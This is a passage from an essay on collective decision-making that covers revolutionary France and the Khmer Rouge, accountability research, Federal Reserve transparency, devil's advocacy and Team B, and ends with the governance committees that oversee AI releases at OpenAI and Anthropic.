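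The objection is much stronger for Cambodia. In 2014 the trial judges concluded that the Standing Committee made key decisions collectively, with a "broad consensus", but they could not tell whether decisions had to be unanimous. In 2018 they found that Pol Pot and Nuon Chea together held the ultimate power to decide. These findings are compatible if the two men consulted the other members but the others could not overrule them.

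The first finding rested partly on testimony from three defendants, Nuon Chea, Ieng Sary and Khieu Samphan. They could have blamed everything on Pol Pot, who was dead, so their account of shared decisions is somewhat more credible. Cohen and colleagues are rightly more sceptical about how the judges used this evidence. Khieu Samphan was never formally a member of the committee, and the minutes of 23 meetings show him speaking only twice, both times to report on political events. The judges nevertheless treated his attendance as participation in the committee's decisions. The appeal judges rejected the finding that he had been at the June 1974 meeting but upheld his conviction.

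### Members who held back

Some members of the French Committee restrained the killing. Eighteen men signed the warrant for Danton's arrest, but Lindet refused and survived. Robespierre protected more than 70 deputies who had protested the expulsion of the Girondins, when others wanted to put them on trial. The Committee also recalled Jean-Baptiste Carrier from Nantes, where he had overseen the drowning of thousands of prisoners.

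Carrier was one of the deputies whom the Convention sent to the provinces with almost unlimited power. Their record allows the closest thing in either case to a comparison between a group and individuals. Woloch notes that the local Terror depended heavily on the character of the deputy in charge. Some deputies killed very few people, while Collot, away from his colleagues on the Committee, helped to direct about 1,900 executions in Lyon. This variation is what one would expect if individuals vary more than groups do. The Committee took closer control of the deputies in December 1793. The comparison is limited, however, because the Convention did not assign deputies at random. Lyon had rebelled, and it would probably have suffered more than a quiet town under any deputy.

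In Cambodia, the clearest attempts at moderation achieved little. Hou Yuon, a former minister who reportedly objected to emptying the towns, disappeared in 1975. In mid-1978 the party's larger Central Committee called for compassion towards people whom enemies had "misled", but the ECCC found that this had no tangible effect. Central control also had the opposite effect to the one it had in France. Historians such as Michael Vickery found that conditions at first varied greatly between zones, and some of the milder areas became much deadlier after the centre purged their leaders and replaced them.

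These two groups show that sharing power among several people is not enough to prevent mass killing. They are famous because they killed so many people, so they are not evidence of how often ruling groups do this or whether single rulers are safer. Mass killing has also happened under one dominant leader. In 1937 and 1938, when Stalin dominated his colleagues, the Soviet police shot about 680,000 people, including members of the party's highest body.

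A historian who wanted to know whether war, shared ideology or collective rule leads to purges would have to include leaderships with less notorious outcomes. Vietnam's Communist leaders had a doctrine similar to the Khmer Rouge's and fought a much longer war. They killed thousands of people in their land reform of the 1950s and imprisoned critics within the party in the 1960s, but they did not execute one another as the Khmer Rouge did.

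## Accountability, secrecy and the quality of group decisions

The Committee of Public Safety had to defend its decisions before the Convention and a public gallery, while the Khmer Rouge leaders hid even their names. Both groups killed some of their own colleagues, so neither openness nor secrecy is enough to make a ruling group behave well. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, can make people think more carefully, but it can also make them say what others want to hear. Its effect depends on who will ask, what they want to know, and when people learn they will have to answer.

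### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people are most likely to criticise their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a good reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people decide rather than about getting a particular answer.

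These conditions matter because people can satisfy an audience without thinking carefully. An adviser who knows that the president wants to bomb can recommend bombing, and one who has already recommended it can put his effort into defending himself. But an adviser who has not made up his mind and cannot guess what the president thinks is safest considering the objections from every side.

Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found three reactions to accountability in an experiment published in 1989. Students who expected to explain their political opinions to someone whose views they knew shifted towards those views. Students who did not know the listener's views thought about the questions in more complex ways. Those who had already committed themselves to a position mostly thought of more reasons why they were right.

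Careful thought can make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades, and gave some of them irrelevant facts along with useful ones. The irrelevant facts had more influence on people who had to justify their predictions.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. A leader who opens a cabinet meeting by stating his preference creates the same problem for his ministers.

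### Judging the process or the result

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared the two by having business students choose which of two beers should get extra marketing money. The students then learned that their choice had done badly and divided more money between the beers. Those who expected to be judged on their decision process put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results.

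Someone who answers only for results has a reason to continue a failing project in the hope that it will recover. Results are also a poor guide to how well people decided. Suppose a careful decision succeeds 70% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. Anyone who judges by results alone will blame 30% of the people who decided carefully and praise half of those who decided carelessly.

Process accountability can also help groups use facts that only one member knows. In 2007 Lotte Scholten and colleagues gave groups of three a hidden-profile task. Groups that had to justify how they decided repeated more of the unshared facts and chose the best option more often. But a review chapter, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, warns that research showing these kinds of benefits overlooks some problems. One danger in government is that officials learn to follow the required steps without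 using them to decide. Johnson's meetings of July 1965 would have looked thorough to anyone checking his procedure, although he had probably already decided.

Responsibility for other people's results can make decision-makers overreact to luck. In *Groups, Group Members and Individuals*, Hart, Marciano and Winter (2017) had 84 students choose between two boxes for 100 rounds. One box contained a coin 60% of the time and the other 40%, but the students had to discover this by playing. After each round they saw inside both boxes. Twenty-four students played alone, and 60 played in fixed groups of three that chose by majority vote without talking.

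Groups and individuals both chose the better box about 73% of the time, which gives a coin in about 55% of rounds. Always choosing the better box would give one in 60%. But when the chosen box was empty, groups were more likely than individuals to switch, even when they had probably worked out which box was better. Voting may have magnified the members' reactions. However, in a second experiment, individuals also reacted more strongly to the last result when choosing for other people.

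These groups gave up too easily, whereas the groups in the experiments on escalation of commitment persisted too long. This may be because the students had invested nothing in either box and had no earlier judgment to defend.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best natural experiment on openness comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which consists of seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that no full record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for their future remarks.

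Few members saw publication coming, and the committee did not adopt it to improve its discussions, so later changes in how members spoke are easier to attribute to publication itself. Greenspan had warned Congress that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) tested whether members became more reluctant to disagree. They argued that members who care about their careers have different incentives to dissent in public and in private. In an earlier version (2004), they found that publication discouraged dissent about both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning on future changes.

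In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) counted the disagreements with Greenspan's proposals in 32 meetings before 1993 and 32 after it. Their count was narrower than Ellen Meade's, which put disagreement at about 30%.

| Among voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements in discussion, governors | 17 | 5 |
| Disagreements in discussion, regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
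| Votes against the proposal, governors | 16 | 2 |
| Votes against the proposal, regional presidents | 19 | 11 |

Disagreement in discussion fell from 15% of opinions to 8%. Easier decisions probably do not explain the drop, since the committee changed the interest rate ten times in the second period and five times in the first.

Swank and colleagues suggest that the governors had moved their real debate to private meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that members exchanged views much more genuinely at the Board's discussions the day before the committee met than at the formal meeting. The regional presidents did not attend these discussions, which may be why their recorded disagreements fell less. But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account cannot show that publication caused the private debates. The governors may also have agreed more because several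 of them were new.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of transparency as well as harm. Members who know that outsiders will read their words might prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect. They might also avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect. Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 members serving in October 1993, using transcripts from the four years before and after the change. They counted the words, questions and numbers in members' statements, and used a statistical model that groups related words to measure which topics each member discussed.

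Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, because a simple comparison of the two periods could also reflect changes in the economy and in how economists talked about it. Newcomers had less established reputations, so they should have cared more about what outsiders would think. The last column of the table gives the extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience in the Federal Reserve. All the changes are percentages of the average before publication.

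| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers quoted when discussing policy | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements about policy | −16% | −34% |
| Questions about policy | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | No significant change | +3.5% |

Members discussed the economy first and could prepare for that discussion. Newcomers brought more data to this part and covered a wider range of topics. In the policy discussion, where members had to respond to Greenspan's proposal, newcomers asked fewer questions and kept to fewer topics. Hansen and colleagues found no similar pattern when they repeated the comparison around an imaginary change in October 1990. Their main results became stronger when they left out the governors, so the governors' private meetings do not explain the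 results.

The evidence of better preparation is stronger than the evidence that newcomers became more willing to agree about interest rates. Hansen and colleagues estimated agreement from the topics members discussed and found a small effect. When they used Meade's direct record of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The drop in questions is more worrying, because members who stop questioning one another may miss mistakes.

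Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. After 1993, the topics newcomers raised at one meeting became better predictors of what Greenspan discussed at the next, by 2% to 12% depending on the measure. This is only indirect evidence of better decisions, because a newcomer can change what the chairman talks about without improving the interest rate he chooses.

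In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to measure the quality of members' advice, using 5,570 recommendations from between 1970 and 2008. After publication, governors' disagreement with the chairman again fell by about 10 percentage points, from 29%, while regional presidents' disagreement fell less than half as much. Yet Iaryczower and colleagues estimated that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy. Members who leaned towards high or low interest rates became more moderate, apparently to look like impartial experts. Their advice improved in recessions but got worse in booms.

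Nobody can directly observe which recommendations were right, so this result depends on the assumptions of a model that correctly predicts about 70% of members' recommendations. Publishing transcripts after five years is also a mild form of openness, because it puts members' reputations at risk without revealing their plans while those plans still matter. A war council that met in public would reveal its plans to the enemy.

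### Leaders who answer only to insiders

A dictator who faces no voters may still have to answer to colleagues who can remove him. Jessica Weeks compared such leaders with personal dictators in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She classified them using experts' answers to questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces and whether the ruling party's top committee was a rubber stamp. She then compared how often different governments started militarised disputes, from threats of force to wars, in the decades after 1945.

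Civilian regimes in which a party elite could hold the leader to account, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely than democracies to start disputes. Personal dictators and military juntas were both significantly more likely to start them than these civilian regimes. Weeks argued that officers are more likely than civilians to see force as necessary and effective, so a leader who answers to officers has less reason to be cautious.

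Insiders may also punish failure differently in juntas than in personal dictatorships. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, fell from power within days. Saddam Hussein, a personal dictator, stayed in power for 12 years after his defeat in Kuwait.

The comparison does not prove that answering to colleagues prevents war. Men who seize personal power may be more violent to begin with, which Weeks treats as part of her explanation. War can also help a leader push his colleagues aside. Experts who know that a leader started a reckless war may be more likely to say he ignored his advisers. The measure also counts minor threats and major invasions as the same kind of event, but a regime that often threatens its neighbours may rarely fight them.

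Colleagues who can punish a leader may still approve his mistakes. Soviet leaders agreed in 1962 to Nikita Khrushchev's gamble with missiles in Cuba, and it was one of their complaints when they removed him in 1964. This outcome accountability came too late to improve the decision.

Under a personal dictator, colleagues answer to the leader instead of the other way round. They usually know what he wants and fear the consequences of disagreeing, so by Lerner and Tetlock's standards he is a very poor audience. Members who answer to one another depend less on one person's approval, but they may still try to please their own side, as the women in the prisoner's dilemma experiment seem to have done. One advantage of answering to outsiders who will read the record years later is that members cannot easily guess what those readers will want to hear.

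### Candour and restraint

Secrecy seems to make disagreement easier. Meade (2005) cites research on the United States Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was about 40% in private votes but only 9% in official decisions. Some justices may have changed their minds in between, but the gap is too large to ignore. But openness does not always suppress dissent. The Bank of England publishes each member's vote, yet Meade reports that its members dissented 17% of the time from 1998, more than twice the Federal Reserve's official rate. A committee's customs may therefore matter as much as whether outsiders can see its votes.

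Secrecy can also encourage a group to take bold action on weak evidence. Swank and colleagues show how this could happen in a model of three officials who should change a policy only if all three privately favour it. Able officials always see the right choice, while the others guess at random. Suppose outsiders, who see only the decision, initially think each official has a 50% chance of being able. If the policy changes, they infer that all three agreed, as able officials would, and raise their estimate to 64%. If it stays the same, the officials may have disagreed, so outsiders lower their estimate to 46%.

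Officials who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the policy when only two of them favour it. Publishing the debate would remove this temptation, unless the officials met privately beforehand to agree on what to say. The bias also disappears in the model if two favourable opinions are enough to justify the change, so it is most relevant to decisions that should require very strong evidence, such as starting a war.

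The Suez crisis is a clearer example of secrecy removing restraint. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, and that Britain and France would then intervene under the pretence of separating the two sides. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, tried to destroy every copy of the agreement, and later told Parliament that he had not known in advance about the Israeli attack. The plan could hardly have gone ahead if Parliament or the American government had known about it.

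But outsiders do not always want restraint. Spectators in the public galleries may have made French revolutionary leaders harsher, and leaders playing the prisoner's dilemma competed more when they had to answer to their groups.

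## Devil's advocates, multiple advocacy and the Team B exercise

Since outsiders may push a ruling group towards aggression as easily as restrain it, psychologists and political scientists have looked for ways to make groups criticise themselves. The simplest method, assigning someone to object, has been tested in the most experiments. There is less evidence for methods that reorganise a whole government, and much of what is known about setting up a rival team of analysts comes from one episode in 1976.

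### Assigning someone to object

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In a modern committee, a devil's advocate criticises the favoured plan without having to propose another. Dialectical inquiry also requires the critics to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. If a cabinet wanted to blockade an enemy that it thought had food for three months, a devil's advocate would attack the evidence for that figure. In dialectical inquiry, half the cabinet would assume that the enemy had food for two years and plan accordingly.

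In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups of business students studied a company's problems and recommended a strategy. In both methods, half the group drew up a plan and the other half attacked or countered it until they could all agree. Both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, and more willing to work together again and to accept the decision.

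Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using structured conflict did better than their average member and made better use of members' abilities than consensus groups did. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on more than one case. Structured conflict again led to better decisions, and practice made all three methods quicker.

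Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe the usual comparison as an "expert-based" approach without conflict, in which people receive a recommendation and nobody challenges it. Many of the experiments therefore set an easy standard, because almost any sensible objection should help someone who would otherwise hear none.

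It is uncertain whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schwenk tried to settle the dispute in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989). *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions. The finding about assumptions was the reverse of the 1986 result.

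Structured conflict does not always help. In *Group strategic decision making*, Fjermestad, Czech and colleagues studied groups that worked online over a longer period. Those using dialectical inquiry took significantly more time than those using consensus and made equally good decisions. They thought they had examined the problem more deeply, but they accepted the decision less. However, participants in a business game described in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) were happier with dialectical inquiry than with either alternative.

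Members' acceptance of a decision matters more in a government than in a class of business students, because ministers have to carry the decision out. Suppose structured conflict raises the chance of choosing a sound plan from 60% to 70%, but resentful ministers lower the chance of carrying it out properly from 90% to 75%. The overall chance of success then falls slightly, from 54% to 52.5%.

### People who really disagree

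Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that assigning someone to dissent would bring the benefits of real dissent. She describes her first test in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups one "member" argued for much more, using the same arguments whether the opinion was presented as sincere or the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

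Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. People in the accountability experiments who had already committed themselves to a view did much the same.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that it made no difference whether a devil's advocate believed the position she was assigned. Participants working on a management problem either knew that she agreed with it, knew that she disagreed, or did not know her opinion. Only a sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to object, led participants to think of more solutions. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with the argument of someone playing a part because they see no point in trying to persuade her.

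Because the scripts were the same, these experiments isolate the effect of the assignment very well. But they measured the ideas individuals came up with afterwards, and more ideas do not necessarily lead to a better group decision. The devil's advocate also had a weaker role than in the 1986 experiment, where half the group prepared a full critique. Devil's advocacy can therefore be better than seeking consensus but worse than real disagreement.

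Experiments on real groups support that ranking. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 managers and other employees into groups of three. In some groups, all three members preferred the same option at the start, while other groups were split. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. An initial split did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, partly because divided groups were less confident.

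In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) then tested whether disagreement improves the decision itself. Groups of three chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each member knew three good and three bad points about the best candidate, and four good and two bad about each of the others. The researchers formed the groups based on preferences that members had stated privately.

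| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The middle row is the most interesting because nobody in those groups began with the right answer. Disagreement helped mainly by making members talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One unanimous group chose its pilot without mentioning any facts. Decisions did not differ significantly between groups in which one member disagreed with the other two and groups in which all three members disagreed with one another.

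The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong was barely significant (*p* = 0.044), and the original hidden-profile experiment of 1985 found no such benefit. Most groups whose members disagreed in this way still failed. They also knew that a right answer existed and that each member held different facts, which a cabinet often does not know.

A ruler can apply this result by choosing advisers who disagree and asking for their opinions before they meet. He also has to avoid making a sincere critic the official devil's advocate. Johnson's White House encouraged George Ball to take that role on Vietnam, which made it easier to treat his convictions as a part he was playing.

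### A language model as the dissenter

Researchers have begun to use language models as devil's advocates, since a model can raise objections without the career risk a person might face. In 2024 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues added one to groups that were receiving recommendations from another AI system. Their results suggested that a model arguing against those recommendations could help groups judge when to rely on them, usually without making the task feel much harder.

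*Voice for the Voiceless* describes a later experiment with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors", who held the power, and one "junior". The groups discussed one problem by ordinary online chat and another with a language model taking part. In some groups the model produced a counterargument after every eight messages. In others the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and presented as its own.

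When the model made its own counterarguments, the discussion felt more open and participants were more satisfied. When it rephrased the junior's objections, participation rose, but juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. They gained anonymity but lost recognition for their ideas. Nemeth's results suggest that seniors may also find it easier to dismiss a sincere objection when it looks like one that a program was bound to produce. The experiment mainly measured how people felt, so it does not establish whether either version improves decisions.

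### Janis's safeguards

Janis recommended a devil's advocate as one of nine precautions against groupthink. Researchers have tested a few of the others, mostly one at a time.

| Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The leader asks every member to voice doubts | Some experimental support |
| The leader does not state a preference at the start | Good support from experiments on directive leaders |
| Separate groups study the same question | Mostly historical cases |
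| The group sometimes splits into subgroups | Tested as part of structured conflict, but seldom alone |
| Members consult trusted colleagues outside the group | Little direct evidence |
| Outside experts challenge the members | Little direct evidence |
| Someone acts as devil's advocate at each meeting | Better than consensus in several experiments, worse than sincere dissent |
| The group studies a rival's warning signals and intentions | Indirect support from groups that predicted an opponent's response |
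| A last meeting reconsiders the decision | Little direct evidence |

Some of the support for the first precaution comes from an experiment that Tom Postmes, Russell Spears and Sezgin Cihangir published in 2001. They gave groups a preliminary task that encouraged either agreement or criticism, then a hidden-profile task. Groups whose first task encouraged criticism chose the best option more often. Kennedy used several precautions at once during the missile crisis, so his success cannot show which of them mattered.

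### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, an American political scientist, proposed in 1972 that presidents use the existing disagreements among their advisers. In his system, called multiple advocacy, officials who believe in different options argue for them in front of the president, and a neutral manager keeps the debate fair.

George thought multiple advocacy could work only under three conditions. The advocates need roughly equal influence, information, staff and skill in argument. The president has to take part and support the process. There must also be enough time for debate, which rules it out in some emergencies.

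The manager, normally the national security adviser, has to maintain these conditions. If the defence department sends fifty analysts and the opponent of a war has two, the manager finds the opponent more help. If nobody supports a serious option, the manager brings in someone who does. The manager also opens new channels of information when the president depends on one source, and arranges independent checks of assumptions that all the advocates share. At the Bay of Pigs meetings, a manager could have asked military planners outside the CIA to assess the escape route to the mountains.

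George warned that a manager should not also argue for a policy, act as its public spokesman or carry it out. This rule is hard to keep, because someone who sees the president every day soon has opinions and a chance to promote them. Henry Kissinger managed Nixon's foreign-policy system while conducting secret negotiations himself. Even a neutral manager has considerable power, because he decides which weak arguments to strengthen.

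I. M. Destler, another political scientist, replied to George that same year, arguing that the system has drawbacks as well as limits. Officials who spend weeks defending an option in front of their rivals may find it harder to give up. They may leak to the press if they are losing, or carry out the president's decision reluctantly if they lose. A president can also stage the debate after making up his mind, as Johnson probably did in July 1965.

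Nobody has tested the whole system of multiple advocacy experimentally. Eisenhower's debates over Dien Bien Phu are one favourable case. Another is President Ford's Economic Policy Board, which Roger Porter described in a 1980 book as a working example of multiple advocacy. Porter had been the board's executive secretary, so he knew it well but also had a reason to think well of it. In both cases the president wanted to hear the arguments, and a president who does not is unlikely to set up such a system or keep it going.

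### Team B

In the mid-1970s some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to President Ford, thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating the Soviet Union. The agencies' joint reports, called National Intelligence Estimates, influenced weapons spending and arms control negotiations. The board proposed a "competitive analysis" in August 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

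In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes three B Teams. Two dealt with technical questions (missile accuracy and air defence), and the third, which became famous as "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the third team, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, the young Paul Wolfowitz and retired generals.

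The Senate committee reported that members of the advisory board took an active part in choosing the teams. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insisted that he had chosen his panel himself, with Bush's approval. The two accounts agree, however, on the kind of people chosen. The panel's own report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies did. They had twelve weeks to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested.

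Satellites and listening devices revealed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not what it wanted them for. According to Team B, the US intelligence agencies had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Most Americans considered nuclear war suicidal, so the agencies supposed that the Soviet Union wanted only to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought they might expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

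The warning about mirror-imaging was reasonable, but the panel made its own theory very hard to refute. It admitted that Soviet leaders had usually been cautious, but attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would become less cautious as they grew stronger, so their past caution could not count against the theory.

Raymond Garthoff, writing in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compared the forecasts with later evidence. His figures show large errors on both sides.

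| Forecast | Number predicted | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies in 1964: Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| Agencies in 1966: the same in mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |
| Team B in 1976: Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |

Team B also overestimated the Backfire's range and the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles, and expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines, and treated that absence as ominous. It thought the civilian economy placed no limit on the military build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in weapons.

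Garthoff concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had helped negotiate the arms-control agreements that some of Team B's supporters opposed, but the counts of bombers and missiles do not depend on his politics. The evidence on Soviet intentions is less one-sided. History News Network describes a later Pentagon-sponsored study that found American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they did not realise how far the arms industry was driving the build-up. But it also found that American officials had played down the danger, stressed by Team B, that the Soviet Union would strike first in a crisis if it expected an attack.

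### Replacing one bias with another

The Senate committee approved of outside reviews but thought the choice of members had predetermined this review's conclusions. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already included people with different views, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did. The agencies had weakened their own side by sending fairly junior analysts to debate Pipes's well-known experts.

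Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team meant to explain why the estimates had been too low naturally consisted of people who thought they were too low. He argued that a similar review in 1962 should have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee was judging the quality of the estimates without asking which were right. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B and maintains that some of the faults the team identified persist in American intelligence.

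Moynihan's argument is sound but limited. A one-sided team can find the best case against an official view, and the agencies had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles for years. But the team's verdict is weak evidence that its case is right. Suppose a threat has a 50% chance of being real. If a balanced team judges such questions correctly 70% of the time, its warning raises the probability to 70%. If a team of pessimists would warn 95% of the time when the threat is real and 85% of the time when it is not, its warning raises the probability only to 53%. The pessimists would be more informative if they reported that there was no threat.

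Team B's effect is disputed. Garthoff thought it made little direct difference to the estimates, though it encouraged the military agencies to take a harder line. Pipes believed it had changed how the CIA's analysts worked and broken a taboo on saying that the Soviet Union wanted superiority. Somebody leaked Team B's conclusions to the newspapers in December 1976, as Jimmy Carter was preparing to take office, so the public heard a one-sided case without the evidence.

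The two technical panels did better. The Senate committee found real give-and-take between them and the agencies' analysts, probably because a missile's accuracy is easier to check than a government's intentions. For questions about intentions, the committee recommended panels with a wide range of views, while Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make their best case. Bush could have combined these ideas by asking a second outside team to argue that the estimates were too alarming, and giving it equally senior members and the same access to secrets as the first.

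## Committees that direct powerful AI

The same questions about membership, secrecy and dissent now apply to a few committees at AI companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable AI systems, groups of about five people can halt the release of a model or choose most of the company's directors. These groups have less direct control over AI than a war cabinet has over an army, but their power will grow if the systems become as important as the companies expect.

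### Who sits on them and what they can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2024) listed four members: Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, bringing the committee to five members if the other four still serve.

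Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). This power comes from OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more data had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back.

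The Foundation's board can presumably change the committee's membership, and most of that board also sits on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to limit this overlap, which required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter is one, and Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote, appears to be the other.

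Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over the company's leadership and less over any particular model. It can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees serving in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. One of the trust's five seats was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left it for a senior job at Anthropic.

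Trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors in consultation with Anthropic, and have no financial stake in the company. They can lose their majority on the board when one of the Trust's seats is vacant. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties.

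The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to establish who could overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a failsafe that required a large majority of stockholders. After reading the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The same report describes a safety and risk committee of only two members on Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to leave decisions about dangerous models to the board.

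Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, at the White House's request, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January. It is not yet clear how large the teams will be or whether they can stop a release. Their members will presumably be employees, so the executives whose decisions they check may be able to dismiss them.

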